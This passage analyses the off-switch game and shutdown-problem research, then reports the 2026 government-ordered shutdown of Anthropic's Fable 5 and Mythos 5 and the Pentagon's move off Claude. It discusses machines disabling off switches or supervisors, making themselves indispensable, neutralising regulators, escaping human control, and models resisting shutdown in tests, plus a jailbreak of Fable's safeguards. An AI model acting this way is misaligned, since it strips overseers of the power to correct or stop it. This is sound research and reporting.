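Bryson also welcomes part of what Coeckelbergh fears. She recalls that cooking and cleaning for a moderately sized family once took two people up to twelve hours a day, and hopes that robots will free more time for friends and family. Saunders's question about what the master wants applies here too. Someone who never liked scrubbing floors loses little by becoming alienated from the work, but still needs the floors cleaned when the robot breaks.

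The argument changes if the machine is a moral subject, a being to whom people owe moral duties. In a 2016 addition to her blog post *clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) agreed that people shouldn't own such beings. She concluded that people shouldn't manufacture them, since people will own whatever they manufacture. Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that people should take seriously the possibility that future AIs will be conscious. If builders produced a conscious AI by accident, an owner who treated it well would be in the position of the kindly master.

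The arguments of Bryson and of Kim's group both depend on people setting the machine's goals. Kim and colleagues wrote that AI "will never refuse" to do what a person asks, but they were discussing systems built for a single task. Today's general-purpose chatbots do refuse some requests, because their makers trained them to. Bryson allows that people may set a robot's goals very indirectly, by specifying how it acquires its intelligence. But the more indirect the method, the less sure the makers can be that the robot has the goals they intended.

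## A machine that can prevent its own shutdown

People who can't be sure they gave a machine the goals they intended will want to be able to switch it off. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Zion's pumps and the farmer's milking robots couldn't stop people from switching them off, but a machine that can make plans and carry them out might.

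A machine wouldn't have to fear death to prevent its own shutdown. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if it's switched off, so it has a reason to keep running until the coffee arrives, even if it puts no value on running for its own sake. The same goes for almost any task that takes time.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), Russell and three colleagues looked for a kind of robot that would have no reason to prevent its own shutdown. Their robot is considering an action, such as booking a hotel for its owner, that is worth u to her. The robot aims to do whatever is best for her but doesn't know u, which may be negative. It can act at once, which bypasses her (perhaps by disabling the switch) and yields u. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer, by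 proposing the action and waiting for her to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose that she judges correctly. She allows the action if u is positive and presses the switch if u is negative, so deferring always yields the larger of u and 0, or max(u, 0). The robot doesn't know which it will be, so it values deferring at the average, E[max(u, 0)]. Since max(u, 0) is never less than u and never less than 0, its average can't be less than E[u], the value of acting, or less than 0, the value of switching itself off. If the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both. The switch is therefore worth

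E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0)

to the robot, which is how much it gains by leaving the decision to her.

For example, let u be +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts without deferring, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it defers, she lets it act when u is +10 and switches it off when u is −10, so the expected value is 6. Disabling the switch would therefore lower the robot's expected value by 4.

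The robot loses nothing when she presses the switch, because she does so only when the action would have hurt her. But if lightning tripped the switch 40% of the time regardless of u, waiting would be worth only 60% of 2, or 1.2, and the robot would do better to act at once.

The robot's reason to defer shrinks as it becomes more confident. If it is 90% sure that u is +10 rather than −10, acting is worth 8 and deferring 9, so the switch is worth only 1. Designers could strengthen the reason to defer by making the robot less certain, but a robot with no idea what its owner likes wouldn't know what to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

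### When the owner can't afford to press

In this game, the owner loses nothing by switching the robot off, unlike the baker who switches off the faulty oven. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't include such a loss, but it is easy to add. Suppose the robot also runs the owner's warehouse, and she would lose c if it stopped. Switching it off now yields −c instead of 0. An owner who judges correctly switches it off only if u is below −c, so deferring is worth E[max(u, −c)].

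At c = 4, she still presses the switch when u is −10, because she would rather lose 4 than 10. Deferring is worth 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4, and the switch is worth 2.4. At c = 12, she would lose 10 by letting the robot act and 12 by stopping it, so she never presses the switch, even when she knows the action will hurt her. Deferring is then worth 2, the same as acting, so the switch is worth nothing.

In this last case the switch works, the robot asks before it acts, and the owner understands exactly what it is about to do. But she depends on the robot too much to switch it off. The robot has not tampered with the switch, and an engineer who tested it would find nothing wrong. The robot also no longer has a reason to keep the switch, since it does equally well without it.

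The owner could recover some control with a fallback. If a temporary crew could run the warehouse and cut her loss from 12 to 4, the switch would again be worth 2.4. She could also ask for a second button that cancels the proposed action but leaves the warehouse running. Cancelling would cause no loss, so that button would be worth the full 4. But it works only if the robot obeys it, and cutting off the electricity doesn't require that.

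Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, would say that the owner at c = 12 has the capacity to override the machine but no propensity to do so. Clark considers a machine with a settled goal, which sees no benefit in correction. Such a machine can comply with human oversight, make itself indispensable, influence its overseers, or remove them. In the warehouse, becoming indispensable would mean raising c above 10.

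Clark argues that even a machine that correctly aims at human welfare may have a reason to get round its overseers. Killing everyone would defeat its goal, but neutralising a few regulators might not. If it simply adds up everyone's welfare, a loss of 1,000 units to each of 100 overseers counts for less than a gain of 0.001 units to each of a billion people. Clark allows that the argument fails if the machine treats the overseers' autonomy as something it must never violate, or if it expects their corrections to be useful.

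This is an argument about incentives, and it is an open question whether real AI systems have settled goals of this kind. But the warehouse owner could get into trouble even without such a machine, because she may raise c past 10 herself by dismissing the people who used to do the robot's work.

### When a helpful robot stops asking

So far the owner has always judged correctly. Suppose instead that she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. If shutdown itself causes no loss, deferring is worth 6 − 10ε, so the robot should ask her as long as she is wrong less than 40% of the time. At c = 4, deferring is worth 4.4 − 10.8ε, and the limit falls to about 22%, because a mistaken shutdown loses more and a correct one saves less. So dependence can give even a helpful robot a reason to bypass its owner, well before dependence is great enough to stop her from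 shutting it down.

A confident robot has reason to ask its user only if she makes far fewer mistakes. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Neth (2025) imagines an assistant called Rob, who thinks a hotel is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to his user, Alice. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right, but less than 40 if it is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. Alice might easily be wrong that often, since people misspeak, lie and deceive themselves about what they want. If a robot is certain of an action's value, an even smaller chance of error is enough to make asking worse than acting. For example, if it is sure that the action is worth 10 and thinks there is a 5% chance that Alice will switch it off by mistake, asking is worth 9.5 and acting is worth 10.

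Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted that robots shouldn't always defer. They wrote that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child a big red off switch. Neth replies that ignoring people is sensible only if the robot's starting beliefs are sensible. This seems to me the most damaging objection to the game as a safety proposal. The game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to write down people's preferences correctly, since the robot would ask. If people sometimes answer wrongly, designers must instead give the robot the right beliefs about those preferences, which is probably just as hard.

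Neth also doubts that every robot would want the information. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to ask, because the answer might mislead it. Even a robot that maximises the average payoff can have a reason to refuse free information if it isn't certain it will draw the right conclusions.

People's mistakes are probably rarer when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this with a number β, which is 0 for a person who never errs and grows as her choices become more random. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact point at which the robot stops deferring. If its beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it defers as long as

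|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, the robot tolerates a β of up to 4. At a β of 4, the owner would allow an action worth −4 about 27% of the time. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the maximum β the robot tolerates.

Agrawal and colleagues also showed that robots that would each defer alone may not defer together. Two such robots still defer if the value of their combined actions is the sum of the actions' separate values. But in several cases where the actions interact, at least one robot does better by not waiting for approval.

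A robot may also know things that its owner doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has some code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while new code is worth −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer, and +5 on version 2.0. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The user and assistant do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code.

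Garber and colleagues found that giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks. When she can see the whole number, it asks about only one of the two kinds of code. She can then infer from its asking which kind of code it has, and she knows enough to use that hint.

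In both examples the user gains when the assistant doesn't ask, at least by the model's measure of value. If that measure leaves out something she cares about, she may lose without having had a chance to object.

Robots that do many jobs raise another difficulty. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave imagine a game of 100 rounds in which action a is worth −1 and action b is worth +1. The robot proposes action a, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that action a is bad, but it stays on because it has 99 rounds left to propose something better. Freedman and Gleave suggest letting the person say "wait" as well as "shut down". A robot that hears "shut down" when "wait" was available can infer that the person has no better use for it. Like the button that cancels a single action, "wait" lets people stop one thing without stopping everything.

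### The shutdown problem

The robot in the off-switch game shares its owner's goals, but researchers who study the shutdown problem ask how to build a machine that people can stop even if its goals are wrong. Nate Soares and three colleagues called such a machine "corrigible" in 2015. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher Thorstad (2026), lists their conditions: the machine must tolerate or help its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, must not manipulate or deceive them, should tend to repair safety measures that break, and must preserve their ability to correct it as it changes. Soares's group tried to adjust a machine's goals so that it would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the group's best result was a machine that had no preference between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

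Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) has a shorter list of requirements. The machine must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Without the ban on causing the pressing, a machine whose goals favored shutdown could misbehave until someone pressed the button.

Thornley proved that these conditions are hard to satisfy together. Suppose a machine can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. The proof rests on six assumptions, including that the machine's preferences are consistent and that it doesn't care about button-tampering as such. Under these assumptions, the machine will reliably prevent the press if it prefers the outcome of staying on, and reliably cause it if it prefers the outcome of shutting down. It will leave the button alone only if it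 has no preference between the two, and a machine that pursues goals competently will usually have a preference.

Thorstad objects that the theorem describes a machine that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad's dog likes to eat disgusting things on walks but drops them when told to. Similarly, a machine might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks, either because the request is evidence that something is wrong or because it cares about doing as people wish. Thorstad concludes that the theorem doesn't show that machines would resist shutdown when they were about to cause a catastrophe. That seems right, but an engineer still has to find out whether a particular machine would stop when asked.

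Some leading AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, although Thorstad reports that clearer instructions removed most of the resistance.

Thornley proposes giving machines no preference between longer and shorter lives. Such a machine would prefer one future to another only if both were equally long, so it would have no reason to prolong its life by blocking the shutdown button. Thornley and several colleagues have trained simple agents to behave this way while collecting coins on a grid. Thorstad objects that this can waste a great deal. An agent that could collect one coin in a short game or 100 in a long one would choose between the games at random and collect about 50 on average.

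Another approach is to rank obedience above everything else. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a machine five separate goals and ranks deference to people and keeping the switch usable above its task. In the example with u, such a robot would defer even to an owner who was wrong half the time, though deferring would then be worth 1 and acting 2. But its obedience wouldn't help her at c = 12, because she still wouldn't press the switch.

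Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argued that a machine should accept redirection even if its code contains errors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, *New paper*, suggests that shutdown might rely on one small module that engineers have verified. That would be safer than relying on the machine to have the right beliefs and goals throughout, for much the same reason that a factory's emergency stop shouldn't run through the software it is meant to interrupt.

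### Threatening a machine

All these designs are meant to produce a machine that doesn't mind being stopped, so threatening to switch it off wouldn't work. If the off-switch robot were told to take another route or be switched off, it might change its route because it had learned what its owner wanted, but not out of fear. People can threaten a machine that does mind being stopped, but it also has a reason to resist shutdown.

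Suppose a machine would lose 50 if its owner stopped it and 15 if it disabled the switch. If she threatens to stop it, it will accept a demand that makes it lose 10, but it will disable the switch rather than accept one that makes it lose 20. The most she can get by a believable threat is therefore the smaller of the machine's loss from being stopped and its loss from resisting. If it expects two demands of 10 each, it will do better to disable the switch at the start. Paul's threat to the Guild had no such limit, because the Guild could not protect the spice.

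Training a machine to care about people may not keep it from preventing its own shutdown. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a toy model in which a machine earns reward both for care and for its own activities, and a supervisor can interrupt it. When the machine was able to disable the supervisor, it did so if care earned it less than about 82% of what its own activities earned. In the simulations, machines trained by being stopped often switched the supervisor off, while those trained by being corrected almost never did. This is only a toy model, but it suggests that correcting a machine may give it less reason to resist than repeatedly stopping it.

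A machine that depends on people also loses more by resisting them. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (Potapov, 2026) starts from a model by Saklakov in which a machine can escape the risk of shutdown by accepting a one-off loss. Suppose the machine gains 1 unit of reward a day, values each day's reward 1% less than the day before's, and faces a 1% chance of shutdown every day. Its future is worth about 50 units under human control and 100 outside human control, so it gains by escaping if the one-off loss is less than about 50. People who foresee this have a reason to shut it down early, which gives it still more reason to escape.

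Potapov argues that a machine which needs people's factories, energy and spare parts would lose a lot by fighting them and would do better to cooperate. By Emerson's equation, the machine's dependence gives people power over it. But Potapov expects this dependence to decline if machines gradually build their own industry away from Earth, perhaps on Mars. They would then have less to gain from a fight on Earth, but people would also have less power to stop them.

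## The eighteen-day shutdown of two Claude models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced the developer of two of the most capable AI models in the world to switch them off. The dispute was between the government, the developer and the people who used the models, and the models had no part in it.

Anthropic makes a family of AI models called Claude. On June 9 it released two new ones, built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting such flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

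Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else, and then told the Treasury secretary. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials phoned the company at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic left them running. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

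### Why a ban on foreigners cut off everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, but it didn't tell the company to switch anything off. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties.

US export law lets the Commerce Department require licences for technology that could help an adversary. The department can publish a rule, which takes time, or privately notify one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence. The law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. The ban therefore covered a Canadian on a work visa at Anthropic's offices as well as a customer in Toronto.

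Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. Lutnick seems to have wanted this. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him that evening that the order meant the company couldn't make the model available, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

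Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner. It also pointed to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department said that using software remotely is not an export.

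*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog, explains why it is hard to say whether remote use counts as an export. Someone who uses Fable remotely receives its answers but never its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The department could argue that a foreign laboratory might ask enough questions to train a copy. But the rules already exempt compiled software when a company releases it to foreigners inside the country, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the original code from it.

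No court settled the matter. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23, but the case ended after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, Legion's law firm.

The government's authority was thus doubtful, and only Anthropic's staff could take the models offline. They did so because the company feared the penalties more than the temporary loss of its best products. Anthropic might have won in court, but a lawsuit could not have been resolved in an evening and could have ended any chance of a deal.

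### How serious the flaw was

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, argued that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, so anyone who gets past them gains Mythos's hacking abilities. In a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026), he added that Anthropic itself had promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks also claimed that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government acted "reluctantly". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

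By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the company repeated the exercise, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, said the researchers had only asked for help that defenders need every day.

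Anthropic had much to gain from this conclusion, but its tests are more specific than anything the government made public. In July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. When asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he said that such work belonged to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (S&P Global, 2026). According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested the safeguards Fable had before and after the shutdown and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong.

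Sacks could reply that it doesn't matter how little Amazon's researchers found, because someone else might use the same flaw to find something worse. Anthropic had tried to guard against this by making Fable refuse many harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, so that a small breach would release only harmless material. The company thinks this is what happened. It accepts that someone may eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous abilities, but nobody had found one by June 30. The evidence favours Anthropic on this flaw, but it can't rule out worse ones in Fable.

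### What the government gained

The order removed both models completely within five hours of the letter's arrival. But if Anthropic's tests were right, anyone who wanted the abilities described in Amazon's report could still get them from another model. The shutdown may have given the government some time. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the government first needed perhaps a few weeks to strengthen its own defences.

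The threat of a shutdown had little effect until Lutnick carried it out. Anthropic let the 90-minute deadline pass, and its engineers flew to Washington only after the models were offline. Serious bargaining followed. Lutnick still had something to offer because he could restore the models, whereas Paul Atreides would have had nothing left to bargain with once he had destroyed the spice.

On June 26 he allowed more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, eighteen days after the order, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable became available again the next day.

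Fable came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. If Anthropic was right about the flaw, the new safeguard's main practical effect was to make Fable slightly less useful.

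Anthropic's promises to the government may matter more. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of June 30 listed three: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to new models, computing power for their tests and staff to work on their priorities. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

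Some of this was already happening, since Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release model testing for nearly two years. Officials also didn't get everything they wanted. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials had insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass, which many experts think no company can build.

Commerce officials could keep Fable off the market but couldn't adjust it themselves. Anthropic's engineers could, and the company had strong reasons to please the government. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, and Bove (2026) suggested in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that investors might be put off by the risk that the government could turn Anthropic's models off whenever it liked. The power to shut Fable off therefore gave the government some power to steer it, but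 only through Anthropic, and only because the company wanted to avoid losing sales.

Other companies noticed the shutdown. In late June OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, released its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate. In September, Axios asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei, and he said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

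### Who lost by it

Most users lost little. Fable had been public for just over three days, too short a time for most people to forget how to work without it. Anthropic confirmed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models would stay available, so someone who had moved to Fable on Tuesday could go back to Opus on Saturday.

Security teams had a stronger complaint, because they were trying to repair software before attackers used similar AI models to break into it. These teams couldn't wait, so the older models were a worse fallback for them. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. The order had "taken the best models away from defenders", in words quoted by Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s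 AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

Legion's complaint is harder to judge. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* quotes Legion's claim that every day of the ban disrupted its product and operations. That may well be true of a company that had rebuilt its product around Fable in three days. But the company presumably had some way of working before June 9, so its losses probably came more from switching back than from having no alternative.

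The best-known foreign complaint came from Al Carns, a British member of Parliament who had just resigned as armed forces minister. He wrote that a foreign government had switched off the most advanced AI model on the planet while British researchers were studying it and companies were testing it. "British hospitals were piloting it," he added. "Not any more." People study, test and pilot a tool before they depend on it, so Carns described a lost opportunity more than a breakdown of services. His warning would be much more serious if a hospital had used the model for two years and closed the department that previously did the same work.

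Carns was right that people in Britain had no say. Mowshowitz cites reports that the British prime minister asked for an exemption for British people and companies, and that the US government refused. The order controlled these users as well as Anthropic, although they had broken no rule and could offer nothing to get the model back. By Emerson's equation, the US government's power over them equals their dependence on American models they can't replace. That dependence was still modest in June 2026, but it will grow if hospitals and companies build their work around such models.

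It also gives them a reason to look for alternatives, which is one of Emerson's remedies for the weaker side. Fortune (2026) reported that many more American businesses were talking about open models, which a company can download and run on its own machines. No supplier can switch off a copy that a customer already has. But the most capable open models were Chinese, and some businesses feared that the US government might ban those too.

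A long ban would also have worked against the government's aim of having American AI companies lead the world, because it would have given those companies' customers more time to find other suppliers. This may be one reason the shutdown lasted only eighteen days.

### A power without clear standards

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) thought the government had at least a plausible legal case. He asked what exactly the government was controlling. Export law fits a model's weights best, but ordinary users never receive them, so a ban on sharing weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might be needed to fix the flaw. The law might also cover particular answers, such as instructions for building a hacking tool. In that case, a ban on all foreign access would make sense only if Fable's safeguards were too weak to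 block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

Rozenshtein objected mainly to how the government had made its decision. He called the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts", and noted that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. The personality conflicts are well documented. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), one source familiar with the government's thinking suggests that, if nobody can make a model impossible to jailbreak, a change of attitude at Anthropic might be enough. The order also followed a bitter dispute over the military's use of Claude. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set standards and a defined process.

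The government's best defence is that it had to act quickly. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. A hacker could exploit a serious jailbreak before a public hearing took place. Kessler said that "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from other departments. Officials also said they had first asked Anthropic to act and had used export controls as a last resort.

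But the need for speed doesn't explain the lack of standards. The Commerce Department could publish in advance how dangerous a jailbreak must be before it will order a model offline, send the letter the same evening, and let the company contest the evidence within days. Anthropic has already proposed some measures of danger, including how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools and how many kinds of attack it helps with. The company also doesn't object to an off switch in principle. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, provided there were protections against political favouritism.

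Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. This comes close to what Pettit calls domination, a power to interfere more or less at will, and Lutnick still has that power even though he now says he trusts the company. On June 18 four members of Congress from both parties had written to ask him what evidence he had relied on, whether he had judged other models by the same standard, and who would decide when people could use Fable again (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

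## The Pentagon's dependence on Claude

The US government could force Fable offline within hours because customers reached it through servers that Anthropic could cut off. Earlier in 2026, the government had decided to stop using Claude in its own military systems. It gave itself six months to do so, although nobody could have prevented it from stopping the same day.

### The quarrel over two uses

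US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that Claude was the first frontier model on classified government networks, which it reached through the contractor Palantir and Amazon's cloud business. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to help bring AI into its work. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a largely undisputed history of what happened next.

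Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. They allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking, but they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human intervention. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a portal through which military staff use AI models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law hadn't been written with AI in mind. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

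On February 24, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it didn't, he would label the company a supply chain risk and shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

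Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to do so. Hegseth announced the label about an hour later and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon made the label official the following week, a move Fortune (2026) called unprecedented.

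### How much the Pentagon needed Claude

The six-month changeover is probably the best measure of the Pentagon's dependence. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs the civil service, blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. But Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep supplying the Pentagon during the changeover, and Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful in the meantime. They preferred six more months of Claude to stopping at once, even though they had called Anthropic a danger to national security.

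Claude's role was fairly modest. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the military used it more like a chatbot than like an agent that carries out long tasks alone. It ran on top of existing software, turned masses of raw information into readable intelligence, and had no connection to weapons. Losing it overnight would probably have slowed analysts down but wouldn't have grounded any aircraft. US forces were using Anthropic's products in their operations in Iran, so the slowdown would have come in the middle of a war.

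The Pentagon had no fallback on its classified networks, where Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later called relying on a single model a mistake, regardless of any dispute. Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the classified networks, but nobody had yet tested its models in those systems, so the deal didn't give the Pentagon a working fallback. In Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (March 17, 2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran.

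Installing a different model takes minutes, according to Scientific American. But the new model must first pass security reviews, and Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon can take months. Each piece of software built around Claude also has to be changed separately.

People take longer still to adjust. Someone who has used Claude for months has learned which requests go badly and which answers need a second look. The replacement makes different mistakes, so they may check carefully for Claude's errors and miss the new ones. Kahn worried that staff would be prone to automation bias, the tendency to leave too much to a machine, while they got used to the new models. The most skilled users have the most to relearn because they have built the most elaborate workflows around Claude.

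Lin suspended the ban in March but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, and it went ahead with the move. On September 10, two weeks after the six months had run out, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Palantir's Maven, a platform that US forces use in military operations, had switched months earlier. In mid-October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change hadn't hindered operations (reported in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, Belfiore, 2026). The removal was therefore probably complete by December 2026.

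Both men had reasons to make the move sound easy. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar's company supplies Maven. Michael's 90% measures how much work had moved, not whether analysts did their jobs as well with the new models. He said that people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, faster than both. Another official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed this on features GenAI.mil lacked, such as the ability to build agents, so the difference isn't good evidence that the replacement models are worse.

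The Pentagon also has more suppliers now. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that OpenAI's and xAI's models joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on August 31. This is Emerson's remedy of getting what the stronger side supplies from another source. If one of the companies refuses a demand, the Pentagon can move the work to another much faster than it could in February.

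### Who held the switch

In a March 2 memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". If he was right, Anthropic had power over the Pentagon much like Paul's over the Guild in *Dune*.

Anthropic denied that it had any such power. Axios' *Anthropic* reports that the company told the appeals court in Washington in April that it had no "kill switch" for a model the Pentagon had deployed and couldn't see how the Pentagon used it. In the California case, it gave supporting details that the government didn't rebut. Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or to a contractor, and after that it can't read what users type, alter the model or shut it down. It can't patch the model like ordinary software, so it has to train a new one, which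 the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before they install it.

The Pentagon thus controlled the off switch for the copies of Claude on its own networks. Anthropic's two restrictions were only contract terms, so if an officer had used Claude to help spy on Americans, the company could not have blocked it and might never have found out.

The government's lawyers later relied on a different fear, that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral and political judgments into a model before delivering it. This fear of steering is harder to answer than the fear of a kill switch. If a company trained a model to give slightly worse advice about one kind of target, the Pentagon's tests might miss it unless they happened to include that kind of target. But OpenAI or Google could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left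 only its distrust of Anthropic as an argument.

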